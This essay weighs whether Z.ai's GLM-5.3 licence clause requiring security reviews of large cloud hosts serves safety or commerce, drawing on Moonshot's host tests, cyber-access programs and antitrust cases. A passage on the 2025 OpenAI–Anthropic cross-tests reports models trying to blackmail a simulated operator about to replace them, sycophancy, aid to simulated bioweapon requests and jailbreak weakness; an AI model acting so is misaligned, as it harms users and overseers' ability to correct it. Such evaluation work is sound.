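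Moonshot has been much more open about wanting money. It has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of the revenue from Kimi K3 on their clouds, according to a Reuters report summarised by Outlook Business. It has apparently offered other large customers similar terms. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies still had to agree on the revenue split, access to data and how to audit the number of tokens used. Without such an audit, Moonshot can't tell whether a host is reporting all its sales. Moonshot would need detailed usage records from a competitor to do this, so even an openly commercial deal can require the host to reveal sensitive information.

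*智谱股价涨超5%，AWS Bedrock接入GLM-5.3并按调用量分成* (吕, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 was available on Bedrock by October. It also cites market reports that Amazon and Google kept about 16 per cent of the Claude sales made through their clouds in 2025, leaving 84 per cent for Anthropic, whose models are closed. The deals may differ in who pays for the computing, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they still indicate how much a developer can gain from being able to refuse permission to sell its models. A cloud company can't sell Claude without Anthropic's consent, while it could sell GLM-5.2 and pay Z.ai nothing. The new clause gives Z.ai a similar veto over the largest hosts.

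### Testing both explanations

The public weights are the most obvious problem for the safety explanation. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model. An attacker could rent a server by the hour and run GLM-5.3 with no filters. The server could even belong to AWS, which would not obviously need to pass the review, because the customer would be running the model. An attacker might not even need to rent a server. noze mentions software that runs GLM-5.2, which is the same size as GLM-5.3, in about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading the rest of the model from disk, although this is slow.

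In Z.ai's defence, many attackers lack the skill or patience to set up a 753-billion-parameter model and would rather open an account with a host. A good review could help catch some of them, just as banks' identity checks catch some criminals even though criminals can also use cash. But it would do little against a government's hackers or a well-organised gang.

But those less capable attackers can choose a smaller host. Featherless's *zai-org/GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the model at exactly Z.ai's prices, and Featherless is far too small to need a review. Z.ai could reasonably reply that it can't inspect every host, that a small company might be unable to afford an inspection, and that a failure at a large host would affect more people. Regulators often exempt small companies for the same reasons. But Z.ai chose a poor measure of size, because a group's total revenue has little to do with how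 much GLM-5.3 it hosts. A rule about misuse would more naturally depend on how many tokens a host serves, or on whether it lets customers fine-tune the model.

The exemption for smaller hosts also fits poorly with the commercial explanation. If Z.ai wanted hosting revenue, it could have copied Moonshot's $20 million threshold along with the rest of the clause. But it may have decided that small hosts were more useful as free distribution. They served customers when Z.ai had too few chips, they make the model better known, and collecting a fee from each would take lawyers and staff. A few very large companies with many business customers are easier to negotiate with and worth much more.

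Those large companies also have some of the most experienced security teams in the industry, so the review covers the hosts that probably need it least. A team can excel at keeping intruders out of its own data centres and still pay little attention to what customers do with a model, but AWS has had plenty of practice with the misuse of capable models. It has sold Claude for years, and more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock by April 2026, according to 吕. A fair reviewer could therefore approve AWS quickly on existing evidence, and a long or intrusive review would be hard to explain on safety grounds.

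The best point in Z.ai's favour is that its licence contains no fee. As written, it lets a company that passes the review sell GLM-5.3 forever without paying. Moonshot showed that a developer can ask for an agreement openly, so Z.ai had no need to disguise a charge as a security measure. But a developer that can refuse a host doesn't have to put a price in the licence. It can negotiate one privately with each host, without being limited by a published price. The reported need for commercial authorisation suggests that Z.ai does this.

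Z.ai's concern about hacking was probably sincere, since it held back the weights and gave selected security partners access first. But the review clause is badly suited to addressing that concern and would be an effective way to get the largest cloud companies to negotiate. The commercial explanation better accounts for why the clause covers only these companies. Even if Z.ai's employees cared only about security, they would still have a conflict of interest, because their decisions would affect their employer's income.

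### A model of the conflict of interest

A simple model can show how that income could change the verdicts. The numbers below are invented and can stand for millions of dollars.

Suppose a host applies to sell GLM-5.3. Let *b* be the total benefit to the host and its customers, and *h* the harm to expect from misuse and security failures. A neutral reviewer approves the host when the benefit is larger than the harm:

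*b* > *h*

A self-interested developer counts different things. It gains *r* from wider adoption of its model, which brings publicity and future customers, and *f* from whatever the host concedes, such as a share of revenue. It loses *d*, the profit on customers who would otherwise have bought from it directly. It also suffers a fraction *s* of the harm, mainly through damage to its reputation, while the victims of the attacks bear the rest. The developer approves when

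*r* + *f* > *s* × *h* + *d*

This condition does not include the benefit *b*. The developer cares about the customers' benefit only to the extent that some of it reaches the developer as adoption or payment.

| | Safe host | Unsafe host |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit *b* | 50 | 50 |
| Harm *h* | 10 | 60 |
| Neutral reviewer | Approves | Refuses |
| Developer's share of the harm, with *s* = 0.1 | 1 | 6 |
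| Developer's lost profit *d* | 20 | 0 |
| Adoption gain *r* | 5 | 5 |
| Developer's verdict | Refuses, unless *f* is more than 16 | Approves with *f* = 3 |

The safe host would do 40 more good than harm, but the developer would lose 21 and gain only 5 from adoption, so it refuses unless the host offers a concession worth more than 16. The unsafe host would do 10 more harm than good, but it takes no customers from the developer, so the developer loses only 6 and gains 8.

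The two mistakes call for different remedies. In the example with the safe host, bargaining may solve most of the problem. If 20 of the 50 in benefits is the host's own profit, the host can offer the developer 18, and both companies will be better off than under a refusal. Customers get the model, perhaps at a higher price, and the developer has in effect charged for its approval. Bargaining with the unsafe host makes things worse. Without a payment the developer would refuse, because 5 is less than 6, but any concession above 1 would lead it to approve. Both companies gain, but the people whose systems attackers will break into have no part in the negotiation.

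A ban on payments would therefore prevent the unsafe host's approval but make the safe host's refusal permanent. A developer liable for more than about 13 per cent of the harm would also refuse the unsafe host, even with the payment of 3. But if it were liable for all the harm, it would demand more than 25 from the safe host instead of 16, because it would take on more risk and still get none of the customers' benefit. To correct both mistakes, someone who doesn't gain or lose from the host's sales would have to make the decision or be able to reverse it.

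### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained the general strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if all of them survive, because they will then charge more or sell less. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the company to lose money first. One of their examples is lobbying for regulations that burden competitors more heavily than the company itself. In their basic model, the strategy is profitable when the market price rises by more than the company's own average costs.

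A security review could easily meet the cost half of that condition. Z.ai can prepare a questionnaire in a few hours, and the host's engineers and lawyers may need months to answer it. The effect on the market price is much less certain. Many smaller hosts sell GLM-5.3 without a review, some at or below Z.ai's price, and customers could switch to one of them if Z.ai tried to charge more while Amazon waited. The theory therefore gives Z.ai only a weak reason to block Amazon to raise prices.

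Z.ai could still lose customers to a large host (*d* in the model). AWS probably takes few of them, since most companies that buy their models through Bedrock would not have opened an account with Z.ai. Z.ai may therefore be more tempted to approve AWS too easily, in return for revenue, than to refuse it. Alibaba competes for many of the same Chinese customers, so Z.ai could lose more by approving it.

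Z.ai can earn more when a customer switches to a cloud company that hosts its model, if the host pays it a large enough share of the sale. Its gross margin on platform and API sales was 24.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 李's report on the half-year results, so a direct sale of $100 left it with $24.60 after the costs of providing the service. If Z.ai received the 30 per cent that Moonshot has asked for, the same sale through a cloud company would bring it $30, and the cloud company would pay for the computing. At 15 per cent, Z.ai would receive $15, which is $9.60 less than from a direct sale. It has not disclosed the actual percentages.

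Z.ai's reasons for welcoming other hosts may also weaken as it acquires more chips. In June it lost little when other hosts served customers it had no capacity for. In September it raised $5 billion, enough by its own estimate to buy nearly 100,000 AI chips, and it plans to use 60 per cent of them to answer customers' requests. According to 李's account of a meeting with analysts, Z.ai said that a shortage of computing power was no longer the main limit on its revenue. Z.ai will need customers to keep those chips busy, and a large host that applies for review next year may be competing for the same customers.

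## How other AI developers vet the companies that use their models

Moonshot AI also competes with outside hosts that sell its models. Before its Kimi K3 licence required some of them to sign an agreement, Moonshot sent the hosts test requests, compared their answers with those from its own service, and published the scores.

### Moonshot's test of outside hosts

Users had complained to Moonshot AI about tool calls by its 2025 model, Kimi K2. A tool call is an instruction that a model writes for another program. If a customer asks a travel assistant for flights to Lisbon on Friday, the model must recognise that it needs the flight search and write the destination and date in the exact format the search accepts. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports large differences between companies hosting the model, which buyers could easily miss when they compared only speed and price.

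The test consists of 4,000 requests. Moonshot checks whether a host's copy of the model makes tool calls on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. Let *TP* be the number of requests on which both make a call, *FP* the number on which only the host does, and *FN* the number on which only Moonshot does. The similarity score, called F1, is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Suppose Moonshot's service makes a call on 1,000 requests, the host makes one on 900, and both make one on 750 of the same requests. Then *TP* is 750, *FP* is 150 and *FN* is 250, so F1 is 1,500 divided by 1,900, or about 79 per cent. Moonshot also reports the share of the host's calls that have the correct form.

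Even a perfect copy would not get an F1 of 100 per cent, because a language model's output is partly random. When Moonshot repeatedly tested its own service, K2 Thinking averaged 76 per cent and never fell below 75.81, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 73. An older version, K2 0905, averaged 84 per cent and has a pass mark of 80. Moonshot sets no pass mark for correct form.

The table gives some of the results from 15 November 2025.

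| Host | K2 Thinking: similarity | K2 Thinking: correct form | K2 0905: similarity | K2 0905: correct form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Passed | 100% | Passed | 100% |
| Google Vertex | Passed | 85.8% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Together | Passed | 84.6% | Passed | 72.0% |
| NovitaAI | Failed (72.2%) | 96.5% | Passed | 100% |
| Chutes | Failed (68.1%) | 83.0% | Passed | 96.7% |
| Groq | Not listed | Not listed | Failed (69.5%) | 100% |
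| Nebius | Not listed | Not listed | Failed (50.6%) | 84.5% |

Two of the 11 hosts failed on K2 Thinking, and two of the 12 failed on K2 0905. Nebius made 644 tool calls, compared with 1,274 for Moonshot's service, and Chutes made 3,657, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot's. Together passed the similarity test on both versions, but more than a quarter of its K2 0905 calls had the wrong form.

Moonshot wrote all the criteria and judges hosts against its own service, so a host whose copy made better decisions than Moonshot's would lose points. But Moonshot published the formulas, the test program and half of the requests, so a host can check most of the result. Moonshot also tested most hosts through OpenRouter, as any customer could, and did not need to see their records or premises. The only penalty for failing is bad publicity, and a host can keep selling the model while it fixes the fault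 and waits for the next round.

Testing a host with ordinary requests can't replace a security review, because the answers don't show how long the host keeps its logs or who can read them.

### Faults on both sides

Some of the low scores were partly Moonshot's fault. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of K2 0905 on vLLM, free software that many hosts use to run models. The engineer got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. Moonshot's template, the file that turns a conversation into the text format the model expects, had two faults. It accepted an important setting in a way that vLLM ignores for security reasons, so the model never got the signal to begin its reply, and it mishandled some empty messages. vLLM also discarded valid calls whose labels had a slightly unusual format.

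After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Another 318 were still invalid, mostly because the model tried to use tools that the customer hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the "Enforcer", but vLLM had no equivalent. Moonshot was therefore comparing its complete service with hosts that had only the published files and free software, but it advised hosts to add a similar component and was helping vLLM build one.

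Moonshot AI also had a commercial use for the results. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* promotes the company's own service alongside the scores and cites an outside evaluation by Andon Labs as evidence that that service handles tool calls much better. This may have been true, but a reader who saw only the table of scores could easily have concluded that the other hosts were careless or cutting costs.

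OpenRouter's data suggest a more innocent explanation. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that OpenRouter has scored billions of tool calls across its marketplace since August 2025. OpenRouter attributes most of the variation to faults in the software that reads tool calls, and has found no measurable harm to tool calls from compressing the weights alone. It now sends fewer requests to hosts that perform unusually badly, and recalculates the ranking about every five minutes. In the first days, the error rate fell by 88 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5 and by 80 per cent for GLM-4.7. A host that fixes its fault moves back up the ranking without asking anyone. OpenRouter has a financial interest in the traffic, but it doesn't train a model that competes with the hosts.

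In April 2026 Moonshot AI replaced the test with a broader one, described in its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The new test covers reading text in images, long mathematical problems and programming as well as tool calls, and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also promised to maintain a public leaderboard and to give hosts early access to new models so that they could find faults before customers did.

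The new test begins by checking that the host enforces Moonshot's settings, including temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* says the company matched the test results of Moonshot's service for Kimi K2.5. But Fireworks uses Moonshot's settings only as defaults and lets customers change them, because developers expect that freedom. On a strict reading, a host could fail the opening check for allowing this. Moonshot has a reasonable argument for the rule, since wrong settings had caused many of the poor results that users blamed on the model. But the two companies disagree about what customers should be able to do, and Moonshot decides the matter because it writes the test.

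### Approval for cybersecurity work

OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their strongest models. The models normally refuse many requests about breaking into computers, and separate filters block others. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, with those safeguards off, the strongest closed models ran code of their own choosing on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The safeguards also hinder security professionals, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before attackers do. Both companies therefore have programs that relax the safeguards for people they have approved.

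Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. OpenAI calls its scheme Daybreak and has two.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, but currently longer |
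| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Break-in tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Defensive work with some general models | Organisations and individuals | None given |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests and exploits, with specialised models | Organisations | None given |

Anthropic lists the evidence a company must provide, though providing it doesn't guarantee approval. A company with its own team of testers must prove that it has a security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an independent auditor's SOC 2 Type II report, or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that the team is competent, through professional certificates, public research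 or a redacted test report. A specialist testing firm can qualify with a single proof, such as accreditation by the industry body CREST. A small firm without any such proof needs a business registration at least one year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent client document.

Most of this evidence comes from outside bodies, and much of it is already public. Anthropic relies on an attestation, a formal statement by the applicant, for the security of the applicant's own accounts and devices, so a company can apply without handing over plans of its network. Z.ai could publish a similar list for hosts.

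OpenAI publishes less about what it takes to pass. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the owner of an organisation's account applies for Blue or asks an OpenAI representative about Red. The organisation may have to fill in a form, and an outside firm, Persona, may check that the business is what it claims to be. OpenAI then carries out "internal eligibility and suitability checks". It considers factors including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability "to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but an applicant can hardly tell how much of that ability is enough. The requirements for individuals are clearer: a paid plan, stricter account security, a physical security key and an identity check. Meeting all of them doesn't guarantee approval either.

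Approval removes only some of the safeguards. Daybreak Blue makes GPT-6 Sol less likely to refuse security work, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its normal safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval. Anthropic relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards, not those on biology, and it bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier. It also requires most approved users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

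### What a refused applicant can do

Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days and keep any lower tier of access it already has. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives possible reasons for refusal, such as a government that could compel the applicant to share its access, or customers that are mainly military or police. An applicant can compare its own situation with these reasons, but Anthropic also decides the new application. It decides alone except for the Specialized Access tier, where it reviews applications together with the US government.

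OpenAI gives its applicants less information. Some can repeat the identity check, but if the account remains ineligible, OpenAI says that its support staff can't overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it. At least once, a technical fault in its verification process led OpenAI to remove access from a number of approved individual Blue accounts. It apologised and asked the affected users to apply again under current requirements, with no guarantee that they would get their access back. A reviewer that accepts it was at fault would normally restore the earlier decision before making further checks, though OpenAI may have doubted whether some of those users had ever passed a proper check.

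Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw its approval "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's August 2026 contract for organisations goes further, allowing OpenAI to take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "or its business", including ending access without a refund. If someone uses a customer's access in breach of the terms, the customer must cover third parties' claims, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. A five-person testing firm probably couldn't negotiate those terms, though a large bank might.

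### Security companies as competitors

Most approved users are customers rather than rivals, but the conflict of interest is stronger when a security company wants to build a product on one of these models. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product or service. It accepts applications for services in which a company's own staff use Claude and deliver finished work to clients, and for certain defensive products in which customers can't direct the model. It does not yet accept products in which customers can type their own prompts. OpenAI bans customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak approval. Selected security companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, can build OpenAI's cybersecurity capabilities into their products through a partner programme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

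OpenAI and Anthropic also sell security tools. OpenAI's Codex Security looks for vulnerabilities in code and helps fix them. Anthropic put its Mythos 5 model into its own product, Claude Security, in August 2026. At the time, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described availability in partners' tools as "coming soon". Launching its own product first gives a developer a head start over companies that need its approval to compete, though it can have good reason to do so, since it can monitor that product more closely.

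The same conflict affects how much others can rely on an approval. The security company Mondoo tells prospective customers that acceptance into Anthropic's programme is "an independent read on how a company actually operates". Anthropic supplies the model and decides who may use it, so auditors would call this a second-party review. The review checks whether Mondoo can be trusted with Claude, not whether Mondoo's products are good.

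Cloud companies have less influence over these schemes than their size might suggest. Anthropic requires human review of automatic safety warnings by default, but Bedrock doesn't yet support it. For now, Anthropic therefore offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations already exempt from its data-retention rules. Anthropic has a plausible security reason for the rule, but it may lead some customers to buy Claude directly from Anthropic.

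### Anthropic's refusals in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic made three decisions that cut off competitors or companies connected with them. In early June it ended most of its direct supply of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 to Windsurf, whose programming tool relied heavily on those models. Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its new owner, Cognition, says Anthropic gave less than a week's notice, too little time to find enough capacity from other suppliers.

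Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to use it for lasting partnerships. He did not offer a security reason. The purchase fell through in July, and Cognition, another maker of programming tools, bought Windsurf instead. Two days after Cognition announced the deal, Windsurf's paying users could use Claude Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic. This timing suggests that the buyer's identity mattered much more than the shortage of computing power, though the shortage may have been real.

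News broke on 1 August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing products, train competing models or reverse-engineer the service. OpenAI told reporters that its use was "industry standard". According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI said it respected the decision but found it disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

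Anthropic's ban on using its models to build competing products was public, and OpenAI had accepted it. But the ban protects Anthropic's business, regardless of who the customer is or how carefully it handles the model. Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Anthropic alone would decide whether OpenAI was testing the model or learning from it to build a better one, and an engineer might do both with the same prompts.

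The third decision affected many more companies. Anthropic already excluded customers in China, and in September it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region it doesn't serve. For example, the ban would cover a Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by Alibaba. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that the Chinese state can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, wherever they operate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an executive told the *Financial Times* that the company wanted to limit military and intelligence use, and estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

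The security case for this decision is much stronger, because the rule applies equally to a Chinese-owned shipping company that doesn't compete with Anthropic, and because Anthropic gave up substantial sales. But the decision also had a commercial benefit. According to The Decoder, Anthropic feared that Chinese companies would use Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. That could help a foreign army, but it would also help Anthropic's competitors. Z.ai responded by offering to help Claude users switch to its models.

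Anthropic's ownership rule has a clear threshold of 50 per cent, so a company can tell whether it is excluded. The GLM-5.3 licence is less clear because it doesn't define "affiliates". An excluded company can't gain access by improving its security, since Anthropic looks only at the owner. It must find a new owner or use another model.

### The OpenAI–Anthropic tests

OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models in June and early July 2025, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interrupted the tests.

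OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, though OpenAI warned that its automatic grading made mistakes. When asked difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of them, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong.

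Anthropic focused on how OpenAI's models behaved in simulated situations where they could do harm. It judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often helped simulated users who asked about making biological weapons or planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with or flattering users when it shouldn't have. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator who was about to replace them.

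Each company published some results that made its rival look better than itself, which is a point in favour of the exercise. Reciprocity probably helped, because if one company had written an unfair test or exaggerated a result, the other could have done the same. But the threat of retaliation can also discourage harsh findings that are true. Two developers who expect to test each other every year might learn to avoid certain subjects, and both benefit if the public comes to believe that the industry can check itself.

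Other protections in the arrangement mattered at least as much. The models were already on sale, so neither company needed a good result to enter the market, and neither could delay the other or charge it for a pass. Outsiders could run similar tests on the same models, although without the relaxed safeguards. But each company wrote its own tests, which may have favoured its own models if it had already trained them to avoid the failures it tested for.

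Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access after the tests but before the results came out. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. The companies still published the results during the dispute, perhaps because the safety researchers on each side had little to do with the sales contracts.

A mutual arrangement between Z.ai and AWS would be less balanced. AWS could ask to run the same security checks on Z.ai's hosting service, which might make Z.ai hesitate to demand a month of intrusive testing. But Z.ai could refuse, because it needs nothing from AWS to keep selling GLM-5.3, while AWS has to pass Z.ai's checks to sell it.

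## What courts and regulators require when a competitor grants approval

If Z.ai refuses or delays approval, a host has no review of its own to retaliate with, so it may take legal action. Courts have heard similar complaints about boiler engineers, dentists and football federations. Most of the rulings apply competition law, which limits what powerful companies may do to rivals. They require far more of a reviewer with a stake in the outcome than the GLM-5.3 clause does, but many apply only to reviewers with more power than Z.ai may have.

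### Hydrolevel's boiler device

A low-water fuel cutoff stops the fuel supply when the water in a boiler gets so low that the boiler can overheat or even explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the American market for these devices for decades, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), and one of the company's executives put its share at more than 70 per cent. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a different design, with a fixed probe in the side of the boiler. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so its level can seem to fall below the probe when there is still plenty of it, and Hydrolevel built in a short delay before the device cut off the fuel. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, a customer of McDonnell & Miller for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

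Both companies needed their devices to satisfy the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which 46 states had adopted. ASME relied on volunteers from industry to write the code and answer questions about it. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the subcommittee responsible for heating boilers. T. R. Hardin, the chairman, worked for an insurance company controlled by the conglomerate ITT, which bought McDonnell & Miller within the year.

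James and his colleagues met Hardin to plan a response, and the two men helped to draft a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get the answer no. Another vice president of McDonnell & Miller sent the letter to ASME, where an employee followed the usual procedure and passed it to the subcommittee's chairman, who was Hardin. He treated his answer as "unofficial", which let him avoid consulting the rest of the subcommittee. The employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it out on ASME's notepaper.

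Hardin answered that a delay made it uncertain whether the fuel would stop before the water reached a dangerous level. An appeals court later pointed out that this was poor engineering, because an installer can mount the device higher. If the water falls by one centimetre during the delay, a probe two centimetres above the limit still stops the fuel in time. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed to meet the code.

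Hydrolevel learned of the letter several months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME's boiler committee confirmed that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning about them at the suggestion of James, who had become chairman of the subcommittee. Customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported Hydrolevel's difficulties in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared all its officials without discovering that James had helped to draft the original question. His role was revealed only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued within a few months. Before the trial it sold everything except the lawsuit for salvage value.

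### ASME's liability

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. American antitrust law triples a successful claimant's damages, and the trial court ordered ASME to pay $7.5 million. An appeals court agreed that ASME was liable but found the amount excessive and sent it back for recalculation. The Supreme Court upheld that decision six to three, though one of the six justices disagreed with the majority's reasoning.

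ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority relied on apparent authority, a rule under which an organisation answers for what its representatives do when outsiders reasonably believe they are acting for it. Customers took the letter seriously because it came from ASME. The justices also reasoned that if ASME were liable only for schemes it had approved, it would be safest knowing as little as possible about its volunteers. Only ASME could introduce safeguards for all of them, and it had already begun to do so by publishing its answers to technical questions. Checking those answers for publication had turned up a few errors.

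The dissenting justices thought the penalty could cripple ASME, a non-profit body that answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. They also thought it unfair that the companies behind the scheme had paid so much less. These are good objections to the size of the penalty, but they are less convincing as a defence of ASME's procedures, which let one man with a stake in the answer write it alone.

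The majority did not decide whether ASME would be liable for an honest interpretation of the code that health or safety considerations reasonably supported, because the case did not involve one. If Z.ai failed a host in a security review because of a real weakness, the host would therefore get little help from the case.

Z.ai is openly both competitor and judge, roles that James and Hardin combined in secret. But Hardin's letter was damaging because customers thought ASME was neutral, and nobody would think that of Z.ai. If Z.ai refuses approval, the licence keeps the host out, whatever customers think of the reviewer. The clause does nothing to prevent a closer parallel, in which a Z.ai salesman tells a bank that a rival host failed the security review when the host had only declined to hand over its network plans.

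*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2011) draws a moderate lesson from the case. It defends letting experts with a stake in the outcome help write standards, provided that the committee balances their interests, the members disclose them, and everyone acts in good faith. Z.ai's price list makes its interest clear, but no one with an opposing interest is there to balance it.

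### Steel pipes and a sincere safety concern

Six years later the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), about the hollow tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings. Nearly all of it was steel until Indian Head began offering a plastic version in 1980. The company asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic tubing in its electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. One of the association's expert panels agreed, and the final decision went to a vote at the annual meeting.

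Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel tubing, and its allies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because Allied had not broken the rules, although it had circumvented them.

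The jury accepted that Allied genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic tubing was unsafe. This belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic might give off toxic fumes in a tall building. The jury still found that Allied had unreasonably restrained trade and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for lost profits, before tripling. Allied then claimed the immunity that companies have when they lobby the government for laws that harm their rivals. The Supreme Court rejected this claim by seven votes to two, because a private association whose voters have money at stake is not a legislature. Following the association's rules was also not enough to protect Allied if those rules lacked adequate safeguards against biased members.

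These findings weaken two defences that Z.ai might offer. The first is that it sincerely worries about hacking, which is probably true, but Allied's concern about fire was also partly sincere. The second is that it followed every procedure in its own clause, but the clause contains so few that this would be easy.

However, Allied acted together with other steel companies, while Z.ai can fail a host on its own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American ban on restraints of trade, covers only agreements between separate parties. If a cloud company that already shared revenue with Z.ai persuaded Z.ai to fail a newcomer, the newcomer could point to such an agreement. The licence is also an agreement, but courts usually tolerate a supplier's terms for its customers unless the supplier has considerable market power. If Z.ai acted alone, the newcomer would have to sue under section 2, which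 requires monopoly power or a dangerous probability of achieving it.

### Dentists and the need for active supervision

A government can give official status to reviewers who have a stake in the outcome, but in the United States that doesn't necessarily protect them from antitrust law. North Carolina's Board of Dental Examiners had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s, kiosks and salons began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and they did.

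In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the board could not claim the state's antitrust immunity. When active members of a profession control the board that regulates it, the board has immunity only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, must be able to veto or change it, and must not compete in the same market.

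The ruling doesn't apply directly to Z.ai, which has no such immunity, but it helps show what kind of government oversight would make a competitor's review more acceptable. An annual report from Z.ai to a ministry would not meet the test. Review by an official who could read the file on a refused host and overrule Z.ai's engineers would come much closer.

### Sports federations in the European Union

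The European Court of Justice has developed its rules mainly through cases in sport, where a federation often approves events that compete with its own. Greek law required organisers of motorcycle competitions to get the consent of ELPA, a motoring club that ran its own competitions and sold sponsorship for them. A rival association called MOTOE applied to hold events in 2000, but couldn't get a permit because ELPA never gave its consent, so it sued for damages.

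In *MOTOE* (2008), the court held that a state may not give an organiser this power over its competitors without limits, obligations and review. MOTOE did not have to prove that ELPA had treated it unfairly, only that ELPA could use its position to favour its own events. Hydrolevel's case, by contrast, depended on discovering who had drafted a letter. A host could hardly ever prove what Z.ai's reviewers were thinking, so a rule about how the review process is designed would be much more useful to it.

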